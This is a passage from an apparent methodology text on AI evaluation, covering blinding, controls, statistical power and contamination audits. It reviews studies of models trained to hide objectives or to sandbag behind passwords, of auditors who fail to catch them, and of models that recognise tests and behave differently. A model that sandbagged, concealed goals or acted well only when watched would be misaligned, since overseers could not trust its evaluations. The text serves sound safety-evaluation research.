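A success rate on planted cases depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. The best tool in AuditBench found 58.0% of hidden behaviours overall, but between 82% and 87% in the models trained on documents. Half the models were trained on documents and half on conversations, so its rate on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A hidden behaviour that developed during ordinary training may resemble neither group.

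An evaluator also can't use the 58.0% as the sensitivity in Bayes' rule to interpret a clean audit. The investigator always gave ten guesses, and every model it examined had a planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to find. An auditor of a real model needs to be able to report that nothing is wrong, and measuring how often that report is correct would require testing the same investigator on unaltered models. Even then, a few cases can't support a precise estimate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no detection rate because it had only ten altered models and one auditing team.

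Natural behaviours can also depend on circumstances that don't affect planted ones. A model instructed to flatter will usually do so even if it recognises a test, while a model that flatters for other reasons might stop. Gupta and colleagues found that several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, repeatedly remarked during Bloom's conversations that they were probably being tested. For capabilities, Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a naturally hidden skill might depend on context in more complicated ways than a skill locked behind a password, or might appear too rarely for reinforcement learning to reward it.

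Failures on planted cases are easier to interpret, because an evaluation that misses a strong and frequent planted behaviour will probably miss a weaker natural one of the same kind. The GPT-5 result is therefore a good reason not to use that model to look for rising cheerfulness, even though the planted version was artificial. Comparisons between tools transfer less reliably, since the tools that helped most on AuditBench's easier models gave almost no advantage on the hardest ones.

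Two of these studies also found behaviours that nobody had meant to plant. Bloom gave the ordinary Claude model a high score for self-promotion, and people who read the transcripts agreed. AuditBench found the invented user messages by searching investigation transcripts for anything odd. Both behaviours were common and easy to recognise once someone looked, so finding them is weak evidence that the methods would catch rare or well-hidden ones. But the self-promotion result, which at first looked like Bloom's only failure, is the experiment's most direct evidence that Bloom can detect a natural behaviour.

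## Blinding auditors, graders and the system under test

Gupta and colleagues already knew the result when they read transcripts to explain Bloom's one apparent failure, and they had a reason to hope their tool was sound. They may well have judged correctly, but people tend to find the result they expect. Blinding means withholding information from a person or system when knowing it could change the result. An AI evaluation has four parties to blind.

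| Party | Information withheld | Bias without blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor, who investigates a model | Which models someone has altered, and how | Looks only for the planted behaviour, or reads ordinary oddities as signs of it |
| Grader, who scores outputs | Which model or condition produced each output | Gives a favoured model the benefit of the doubt |
| Data analyst, who draws a conclusion from the scores | Which scores belong to which model | Adjusts the analysis until it gives the expected answer |
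| Tested system | That this is a test, and what it is for | Behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use |

### Codes, keys and a fixed analysis

Suppose evaluators collect 200 answers from each of two models to find out whether the new one gives less unsafe medical advice than the old one. Someone who won't be grading gives every answer a random code, shuffles all 400, and stores the key linking codes to models where the graders can't open it. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the key (a short fingerprint of the file) lets anyone confirm later that nobody changed it. The same person also removes system prompts, as in the Bloom experiment, along with file names and any sentence in which a model names itself.

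Graders may still recognise a model by its writing style, such as a fondness for bullet points. Evaluators can check this by asking them to guess which of the two models wrote each of 100 randomly chosen answers. Someone with no information gets 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a grader who gets 75 right can probably tell the models apart. The grades may still be unbiased, because if the new model really is safer, graders may guess correctly just by assigning it the safest answers. Asking graders to explain each guess helps to separate guesses based on style from guesses based on safety. Converting everything to plain text removes some stylistic clues, but heavier rewriting could change the content the graders are supposed to judge.

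The analyst should decide on the exclusions, the main comparison and the statistical test before seeing any results. The analyst can safely test the code on scores with shuffled labels, then run it on groups called A and B, and only then open the key showing which group is which. An analyst who instead tries five independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has about a 23% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Someone hoping for a null result can similarly drop the tasks on which the models differ. Blinding fails if something else identifies a group, for example if only the new model has missing scores. Any change to the analysis after the key is opened should be labeled as such.

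Blinding auditors usually requires separate teams, one to alter the models and one to investigate them, with a third party holding the answer key. File dates or a careless remark can leak the answer. An auditor who names the planted behaviour but can't point to evidence for it may have learned it from such a leak. Auditors also shouldn't know how many models have been altered, unless the evaluators allow for this when interpreting the result. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trains two nearly identical models, one of them partly on harmful data, and another team tries to pick out the harmful one. A guess is right half the time, so one success is weak evidence, but five in a row would happen by luck only once in 32 attempts.

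### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blinded audit at Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models (which score answers during training) without revealing this objective. The training documents described 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films.

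Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its replies. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team without the training data failed, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success depended heavily on having samples of that data. This is plausible, because the data included documents about the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. However, we can't tell from one failure whether the missing data was the cause, because the fourth team also lacked the weights and may have been less skilled or less lucky.

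Later work supports the view that questioning a model may not be enough. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the same objective. Two techniques for making a model write in a different voice had revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but both rates were close to zero on the replica. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active when the replica exploited a flaw. However, they knew what to look for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blinded team.

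*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that greater access to a model improved audits only marginally, but its experiments went no further than access to internal activations and did not test access to weights or training data. Its finding therefore doesn't contradict the result of the 2025 game.

Human teams can do a blinded audit of a particular model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start again with no memory of earlier attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that was given the same challenge as human teams and uncovered the model's hidden goal. An investigator trained after the challenge was published may lack this advantage, because its training data could include the answer.

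Every team in the 2025 game examined an altered model, so the game had no negative control. A team that suspected every model of having a hidden objective would always have been right.

### Two sandbagging models among five

The UK AI Security Institute added negative controls in a game that it ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on at least one test and three that were benign. The auditors had to identify the sandbagging models. The first team built all five to make this difficult, and some of the benign models had harmless habits that could look suspicious.

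Before the audit, each model had to meet a condition confirming whether it was sandbagging. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password, and the password could not contain any help with the task. The gap also had to be replicable and statistically significant on 100 questions. A 10-point gap isn't always significant. If the password turns 15 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong, the p-value is about 0.04, but if those numbers are 20 and 10, it is about 0.10.

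A benign model had to score no more than 5 points below the ordinary model it came from on every test in the game. The researchers had no reliable way to show that a larger loss was real damage and not a hidden ability, so they couldn't have been sure the model was benign. Two of the benign models lost around 10 points on a set of hacking puzzles, so the researchers left out the results for those models on that set.

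The auditors could not see how the five models were trained and were not allowed to work out which model each was derived from. They had to disclose any leak. They also couldn't use comparisons among the five as evidence, since a real evaluator often has only one suspect model, but they had a weaker model that they knew to be benign. A referee enforced the rules.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which check a model's activations for signs of deception. They then had another 80 hours, when they could also train the models. They weren't told their results from the first phase before starting the second. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one, and explain their evidence clearly.

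| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors were right about one model out of five in the first phase and two, Cedar and Maple, in the second. In the second phase they also abandoned their correct suspicion of Oak. The researchers think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities to meet the winning thresholds. Coin flips would give one correct answer or none about 19% of the time, so the first-phase score doesn't show that the auditors were worse than chance.

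The auditors' results on the benign models, which served as negative controls, were more informative than their total score. In the first phase, the auditors suspected all three benign models and recommended only Cedar, a sandbagging model, as fit for deployment. Without the benign models, they would have scored one out of two, and nobody would have seen how readily they raised false alarms.

Yew was the auditors' own trusted reference model, with extra layers that changed only its apparent size. The auditors found it suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Blinding hid Yew's identity, but they still expected the suspect models to be more capable than the reference, so ordinary weakness in an apparently larger model looked deliberate.

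In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models, were moderately suspicious of the other, and wrongly accused none of the three benign ones. This easier positive control shows that their methods could work, and it suggests that the difficulty of the final models contributed a lot to the later failure.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also got a much better result with models that weren't trained to conceal anything. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two benign ones. Sabotage and sandbagging are different behaviours, so concealment may not explain the whole gap between the studies. Still, success at finding overt sabotage is poor evidence that the same audit would find a model trained to hide its behaviour.

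### Findings made after the key was opened

After the sandbagging game, the researchers investigated what the auditors could have done better. They found that training Oak on one correct demonstration would have raised its score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points. The auditors had run out of time to try this, and the researchers believe the result would have persuaded them. But Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging.

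Maple's case shows how knowing the answer can make a method look better. The auditors compared Maple's probe readings on the tests with its readings on a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference looked suspicious. After the game, the researchers tried a larger and more varied set of conversations, and the difference disappeared. Using a larger set is sensible whatever the answer, but so are many other choices, and someone who already knows that Maple is benign can keep trying them until the false alarm goes away. A blinded auditor can't do this, because they don't know that the alarm is false.

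The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and found promising signs in both sandbagging models, where features for hedging and programming errors were active. But the unaltered Llama model had a highly active feature for refusing unethical requests, though it refused nothing in these tests. A blinded auditor could have taken that as evidence of sandbagging too. Some of the more convincing comparisons also used the unlocked or original versions of the models, which the auditors didn't have.

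*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that success after the game is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won. Findings made after the game are useful for choosing what to try next. To confirm one, the researchers would need to write down the method, fix its settings, and give it to new auditors with new models.

### Testing descriptions on unlabelled samples

The same problem arises when someone compares two models and describes how they differ, because it's easy to find patterns in a few dozen answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated procedure to test each description on answers whose source is hidden.

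Models A and B answer the same prompts, which the software sorts into groups by topic. It sets aside some prompts from each group, and keeps all the answers to a prompt together so that near-copies can't end up in both the set-aside answers and the rest. A language model reads about 20 labelled answers from each model and describes how A and B differ. Another language model receives this description and a single answer to one of the set-aside prompts, without being told which model wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of A rather than B. After 80 to 400 ratings, half for each model, a statistical test checks whether A's answers tended to get higher ratings.

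One set of prompts had 135 groups and so produced 135 descriptions. If the two models were identical and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about seven descriptions would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method to control this. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i for which

p-value at rank i ≤ (i / m) × 0.05

Every description up to that rank passes. If only one passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0004, but if 40 pass, the fortieth can have a p-value as high as 0.015. Under the method's assumptions, on average at most 5% of the reported differences will be false.

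As a positive control, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas, such as someone interested in music, and ran the procedure four times for each. At least one description matched the persona in all 144 runs, but this test is easy to pass because each run could produce up to 35 descriptions. The average share of topic groups that recovered the persona, 65%, is more informative. This share ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights. The model rarely expressed opposition to LGBTQ rights even when told to, so the low rate probably reflects a weak manipulation more than a failure of the procedure to detect the persona.

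They then compared models before and after three real changes. The first was reasoning distillation, which trains a model on another model's written reasoning. The second was an edit to ten facts stored in a model's weights, and the third was an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Prompts about personality and values (135 groups) | Sentences to complete (50 groups) |
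|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 |
| Removing Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The edits had odd side effects. After one edit about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about entertainers. A conventional test of the same model, which measured how likely it was to answer "yes" or "no", had shown almost no change.

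The zero for Harry Potter is a null result supported by a good positive control. The same prompts revealed 108 differences after distillation, with only 120 ratings per description compared with 400 here. But distillation is a large change, and the procedure could still have missed a small one. The ten differences in completed sentences also show that the null result applies only to prompts about personality and values. Comparing two batches of answers from a single unchanged model would be a cleaner negative control, since any reported difference would be false.

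The procedure can miss a real difference if the first language model mixes up the two models in its description. The second language model then rates the answers in the wrong direction, and the one-sided test discards the description. The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the choice of the second language model. For the edited facts, an average of 29 passed with Qwen, but only 14 with Gemini and 17 with GPT-5-nano. Passing the test shows only that a description helps identify the model, and Pope and colleagues caution that some of its details may still be wrong.

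These results also suggest that hiding model names may not blind graders, since a grader who has learned two models' habits could probably often tell which one wrote an answer. After distillation, the second language model could often do this from one short answer, even though Pope and colleagues had removed the distilled model's reasoning. For descriptions that passed on the personality prompts, it gave the higher rating to the right model in about 74% of random pairings.

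### When the tested model recognises the test

The system under test is the hardest to blind because it has to read the test. A prompt can reveal that it is part of an evaluation, much as the people questioning the horse Clever Hans unintentionally revealed the answers. Signs can include an overly tidy scenario, an invented company name, or a question from a famous benchmark. A model's ability to recognise such signs is called evaluation awareness.

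Needham and colleagues measured how well models can recognize evaluations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. But these models were asked directly, and a model might not consider the question during an ordinary test.

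Evaluators can also count how often a model says unprompted that it is being tested, as several newer models did in Bloom's conversations. This count misses models that recognise the test without mentioning it, and a remark doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. To measure that change, evaluators can run the same scenarios with and without an obvious sign of testing. If a model flatters users in 30% of the scenarios without the sign and 12% of those with it, the sign probably affects its behaviour. If the rates are equal, being tested may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can check whether the comparison detects the effect by running it on a model built to stop flattering users whenever it recognises a test.

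Evaluators can easily remove some of the clues that a scenario is a test. They can delete system prompts that mention testing, replace invented names, and base scenarios on real requests. They can then ask a separate model to sort the resulting test scenarios from real conversations. If it can tell them apart, the tested model probably can too.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also undermine a positive control. Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of models planted to flatter users. Suppose also that some models learned to flatter through ordinary training but behave well whenever they recognise an evaluation. If they recognise this one 60% of the time, it will catch 90% of the remaining 40%, or 36%. With the earlier prior of 20% and specificity of 95%, the probability that a model flatters despite a null result rises from 2.6% to about 14%. The evaluation would still pass its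 original control, because the planted models flatter even when they recognise the test.

Training a model to reveal a hidden ability has the same weakness. One demonstration was enough to reveal the abilities of both sandbagging models in the UK game, but neither had any reason to treat training differently from other situations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a future model might perform well on tasks that look like training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. Evaluators can check for this by testing the trained model on different tasks, but the result could be hard to interpret. For example, training Oak on other kinds of task barely improved its performance on the hacking puzzles, so an evaluator who saw only that result could have concluded that Oak had no hidden ability.

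## Finding the smallest difference an evaluation can detect

An evaluation that passes an easy positive control may still miss smaller differences. Evaluators therefore need to know its smallest detectable difference, which is the smallest true difference it would detect with a stated probability, commonly 80%.

### Planting a difference at several strengths

To find the smallest difference an evaluation can detect, evaluators introduce the same kind of difference at several sizes, repeat the evaluation many times at each size, and plot how often it detects the difference. The CDC did much the same when it diluted its virus sample step by step.

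Suppose an evaluation compares two models on 870 questions about contracts. The evaluators start with two equally accurate models that disagree on about 10% of the questions, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. They turn a few of one model's right answers into wrong ones, chosen at random, and run their usual statistical test. If they repeat this many times with fresh samples of questions, they will get roughly these results:

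| Planted fall in accuracy | Repeats in which the test reports a difference |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 point | 15% |
| 2 points | 46% |
| 3 points | 80% |
| 4 points | 96% |

The smallest detectable difference is 3 points. The top row is a negative control, so its detection rate should match the false-positive rate the evaluators chose, which is 5%. If it were 20%, the test would be faulty and the detection rates in the other rows would be too high.

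Evaluators should start with two real models, because each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong, and these differences can hide a small drop in performance. If they compared one model's answers with a damaged copy, the two sets would differ only at the planted errors, and almost any test would detect the difference. The number of repeats also matters. After 100 repeats, an observed detection rate of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

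Editing the answers tests only the statistics, because the edited answers never pass through elicitation or grading. To test those parts too, evaluators have to weaken the model itself, for example by hiding more and more of each contract. They also need a manipulation check at each strength, since hiding twice as much text may not double the number of errors.

An evaluation's result can be hard to use without a check of the smallest difference the evaluation can detect. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested whether the internal states of eight language models could predict people's brain activity while they listened to speech or watched films. To check the analysis, Jia simulated brain responses by multiplying a planted signal by a strength and adding random noise, with 100 random versions at each strength. The analysis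 detected the signal 80% of the time at a strength of 1.49.

That number is on the simulation's scale, and Jia warns against converting it into a real effect size. The simulation shows that the analysis can recover a signal if it is strong enough, but not whether signals in real brains are that strong. One especially strong planted signal gave a prediction score of 0.99, while the average correlation in real recordings was below 0.01 in all three main datasets.

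For dangerous capabilities, evaluators often want to know whether a model has passed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this case mathematically. They place capabilities on a single scale of danger and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate for the model. If the tests have the same sensitivity rate r at every level, then

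P(threshold crossing detected) = 1 − exp(−r × distance past the threshold)

With r = 1, a model has to be 1.6 units past the threshold before the tests have an 80% chance of detecting the crossing, and with r = 0.5, it has to be 3.2 units past. If no test covers the levels just above the threshold, r is zero there, and a model can cross the whole gap undetected. The units are arbitrary. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are hard to estimate for real tests. Planting capabilities at several levels would be one way to estimate them.

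### How many items a comparison needs

Evaluators can also calculate in advance how many test items they need. Suppose an update may have lowered a model's accuracy from 70% to 67%. The evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large (80% power), using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per version is

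items = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.85 comes from adding 1.96, for the 5% false-positive rate, to 0.84, for the 80% power, and squaring the sum. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 questions for each version.

If both versions answer the same questions, they need far fewer. A question that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better, so the calculation depends on how often they disagree:

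items ≈ 7.85 × share of items on which they disagree / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the old and new versions disagree on 10% of questions, about 870 questions are enough. The evaluators would expect only the old version to be right on about 57 questions and only the new version to be right on about 30.

The reduction in questions depends on how similar the two models are. If they disagree on 20% of questions, the number needed doubles to about 1,740. If they agree no more often than chance, they disagree on about 43%, and using the same questions for both doesn't reduce the number needed. Evaluators can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot run before deciding how many questions to write.

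Small differences take more questions to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall of 1.5 points takes about four times as many questions as detecting a fall of 3. A benchmark of 200 questions on which two models disagree 10% of the time cannot reliably detect a gap below about 6 points. Grading errors further increase the number of questions needed. A grader with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity shrinks a 3-point gap to 2.1 points, which roughly doubles that number, even before counting the extra disagreements its errors create.

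### Why repeated runs are not new items

An evaluator with only 100 questions might run each one ten times and treat the results as 1,000 independent answers. But a model that fails a hard question once will probably fail it again, so the later runs add much less information than new questions would. The equivalent number of independent answers is

items × runs / [1 + (runs − 1) × correlation]

where the correlation measures how closely runs of the same question resemble each other. If it is 0.6, the 1,000 answers are worth about 156. No number of repeats could raise this above 167, which is 100 divided by 0.6. For a model with 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, but an evaluator who counted 1,000 separate answers would report 3.

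Repeated runs still help measure how reliably a model answers those particular questions, but they can't show how it would do on others. Repeated tests of a single model organism have the same limit.

### Estimating sensitivity from a few controls

Suppose an evaluation detects the planted behaviour in nine of ten independently built organisms. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. At the lower end, the evaluation would miss nearly half of these cases. With the earlier prior of 20% and specificity of 95%, the chance that a model has the behaviour despite a null result could range from below 0.1% to about 11%.

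Adding more controls narrows the interval slowly. Detecting 45 of 50 gives an interval of about 78% to 97%, and detecting 90 of 100 gives about 82% to 95%. Few evaluators have the resources to train 100 model organisms, so it's usually more honest to report "nine of ten" with its interval than "90% sensitivity". The interval applies only to cases like the ones tested.

### Equivalence tests

A result that is "not significant" means only that the data would not be very surprising if the two models were equally good. The data might be just as compatible with a large difference. To claim that the models are about equally good, evaluators need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a bound fixed in advance.

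Suppose the evaluators decide beforehand that a change of less than 3 points in either direction wouldn't matter. They test separately whether any fall is smaller than 3 points and whether any rise is, each with a 5% false-positive rate. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. In the results below, the two models disagree on 10% of questions and the new model scores 1 point lower.

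| Questions | 90% interval for the fall | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.7 to 4.7 points | No | No |
| 2,000 | −0.2 to 2.2 points | No | Yes |
| 8,000 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | Yes | Yes |

With 200 questions, the evaluators can't claim either a difference or equivalence, but with 8,000 they can claim both, because the fall is real and too small to matter. If the models are in fact equally accurate, the evaluators need about 950 questions for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 3 points, slightly more than the 870 needed to detect a 3-point fall.

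The bound should come from the decision that depends on the result. For example, it could be the largest increase in a dangerous capability that a developer would accept without adding safeguards. It should be set before anyone sees the data, because someone who sees an interval ending at 4.7 points can always declare that only changes above 5 points matter. Jia had not set a bound in advance and therefore reported intervals without a formal equivalence test. For one dataset, the average correlation was 0.006, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.014. Readers can compare this with whatever correlation they would have considered useful, but Jia can't claim that the effect is negligible.

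### CleanScore and leaked benchmark questions

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, report unusually detailed measurements of what their method can miss. CleanScore checks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It gives the model each public question and two rewordings that keep the numbers and the answer. If the model does better on the public wording, it may have seen that wording before.

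The reworded questions might also be harder than the originals. To allow for this, the researchers wrote control questions that had never been public and reworded them in the same way. Any gap between the original and reworded controls must come from the rewording or from chance. CleanScore reports a leak only if two intervals exclude zero: the one for the gap on the public questions, and the one for what remains of that gap after subtracting the control gap and allowing another 2 points for differences between the two sets.

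In their first test, the researchers trained some copies of two small models on arithmetic practice plus half of the audit's public questions, and other copies on the practice alone, with ten training runs of each kind. In SmolLM2-360M, exposure to the questions raised the advantage on public wording by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the increase was 4.3 points, but the interval ran from −1.8 to 10.4.

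Exposure was therefore clearly detectable only in SmolLM2, the model family with the smaller estimated effect. Qwen's results varied about four times as much between training runs. Reporting a single "smallest detectable difference" for an evaluation can be misleading, because it also depends on how noisy the tested model is. The researchers had named Qwen in advance as their main test and SmolLM2 as the replication, so they couldn't present the successful result as the main one.

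They then audited five open models on 200 mathematics questions from the benchmark GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. CleanScore claimed no leak in any of the ten combinations. To find out what these nulls were worth, the researchers planted advantages of known size in the recorded results and counted how often the audit detected them. These are the detection rates for GSM8K:

| Method | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
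|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for the public gap alone, 200 questions | 53% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Full claim rule, 200 questions and 60 controls (as used) | 0% | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| Full claim rule, 200 questions and 200 controls | 1% | 13% | 54% | 91% |
| Full claim rule, 800 questions and 200 controls | 6% | 58% | 98% | 100% |

The first interval has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 8 points, but the full rule as used doesn't reach 80% even at 20 points. On ARC, which had just 40 control questions, the full rule flagged a planted 10-point advantage in only 11% of audits. With so few control questions, the estimate of the control gap is imprecise, and subtracting it makes the result imprecise too.

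In return, the rule almost never raises a false alarm. It flagged at most 0.4% of simulated audits with nothing planted. This low rate is useful for someone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a benchmark, but a null result from the rule is weak evidence that no leak occurred. A null result from the first interval is more informative, but that interval can't separate the effect of a leak from the effect of rewording.

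A smaller audit would have been less able to detect a difference than one might expect, because Opoku and Banahene use a more cautious interval that stays valid for small samples when there are fewer than 200 questions. At 100 questions, this interval extends 27 points in each direction regardless of the data, so the audit has essentially no chance of detecting a ten-point advantage.

### Leaks that rewording doesn't reveal

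Those detection rates apply to a gap between two wordings, but they don't show how large a gap a real leak would cause. To measure this, the researchers trained four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the public wording of 100 GSM8K questions and compared the change in accuracy on those questions with the change on 100 questions they hadn't leaked. They did this four times for each model.

On average, leaking a question raised accuracy by 25 points on its public wording (95% interval 18 to 33) and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen (95% interval 13 to 26). The audit subtracts the second gain from the first, so the 25-point gain appears as a gap of only 6 points.

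By this estimate, the audit missed 76% of the effect. The interval runs from 50% to 113%, so Opoku and Banahene call the missed portion "a substantial share" rather than "most". A value above 100% would mean the models gained more on the rewordings than on the leaked text. This happened in one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, which gained 18 points on the leaked text and 21 on the rewordings. Its gap was in the wrong direction even though it had learned many of the leaked answers.

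The three extra training runs per model did not narrow the interval, because every run used the same questions. Adding questions and models would have helped more.

Together, the two results mean that even if every question in the GSM8K audit had leaked, a typical gap would be about 6 points, and the claim rule would flag a gap of that size in no more than 5% of audits. The models in this experiment were small and the researchers leaked the questions deliberately, so the figures may not apply to large models that were exposed to a benchmark by accident. But any audit that compares a question with a rewording of it could miss leaks in the same way.

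The researchers had a different problem when they tried to plant a leak on ARC. Their training examples ended with the letter of the right answer, such as "Answer: A.", but their scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option, without showing it any letters. The training made the model favour whichever option came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points.

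The training loss fell as though the training had worked, but a manipulation check caught the failure. The researchers had required scores on the leaked questions to rise by at least 5 points relative to the others, but they fell by 22. Without that check, the researchers might have taken the audit's null result as evidence about its sensitivity, even though they had failed to plant a leak for it to find.

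They then replaced the letter with the text of the right answer, and accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 49 points relative to the other questions. The audit still did not detect the leak, measuring a gap of −2 points (interval −11 to 7). Its rewordings for ARC change the question but keep the answer options, so a model that has memorised the right option picks it in both versions. They disclose that their original plan ruled out further ARC studies after the failure, and they invite sceptical readers to discount the second attempt.

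They also did a sham run, which repeated the training without the leaked questions. None of the three measured differences exceeded 2 points, so training alone was unlikely to have produced a 49-point gain.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

The same questions apply when the evaluation is a trial with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, 76 with the internet and 77 with the internet and the leading language models of the time. The researchers who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

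The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with language models greatly reducing the completion rate, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

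The researchers expected completion rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with language models, and chose the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Completion was much rarer than they expected, at 6.6% in the internet group. They calculated afterwards that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%). An 80% chance of detection would have required a rise to roughly 20%, about three times the internet group's rate.

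Even a doubling of the number of novices who succeed could matter to someone assessing the risk. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, using the trial's one-sided 5% test. If completion in the internet group had been near the expected 19%, about 70 per group would have been enough to detect a doubling.

### Whether low completion hid a benefit

When almost everyone fails, you can't tell from the completion rate who nearly finished and who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore also tracked progress through the steps of four tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step with language models than without. The probability that language models helped people get further, estimated with a statistical model, was between 81% and 96% for each task.

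The 21 wins out of 22 are less impressive than they may sound, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. The steps are therefore no more independent than repeated runs of one question. The results for individual tasks are similar but uncertain. With language models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). But the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, and leaving out people who dropped out can bias a comparison.

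They also combined all five tasks in an analysis that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Low completion probably hid a modest benefit on some of the earlier work. It is much less certain whether that benefit would have led more people to finish all three core tasks if they had had more time.

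A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. It examines the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with language models had requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

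However, many of the 56 had requested the right pieces along with others. The reanalysts checked laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), compared with the 12 out of 56 (21%) that the original count implied. But the 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so the people who chose wrongly might not have done as well even with better advice.

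Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice about this choice and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They suggest that trials with more advanced models could find a larger benefit. The 2025 result would therefore be weak evidence about newer models even if its interval were narrower.

### The missing positive control

The trial had no positive control, meaning a group that received help the researchers already knew to be effective. The internet group was the comparison, and the other group had the language models being tested. The trial therefore couldn't show whether effective help would have raised the completion rate in eight weeks.

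The closest thing to one was the standard for success at producing a virus. After the trial, but before learning which results came from which group, the researchers lowered the required amount to a fifth of the original, partly because participants had received so little material. They based the new standard on what their own staff could achieve. Like a reference solution for a coding task, the new standard helps show that skilled people could pass with the materials available, but not that advice could bring a beginner to that level.

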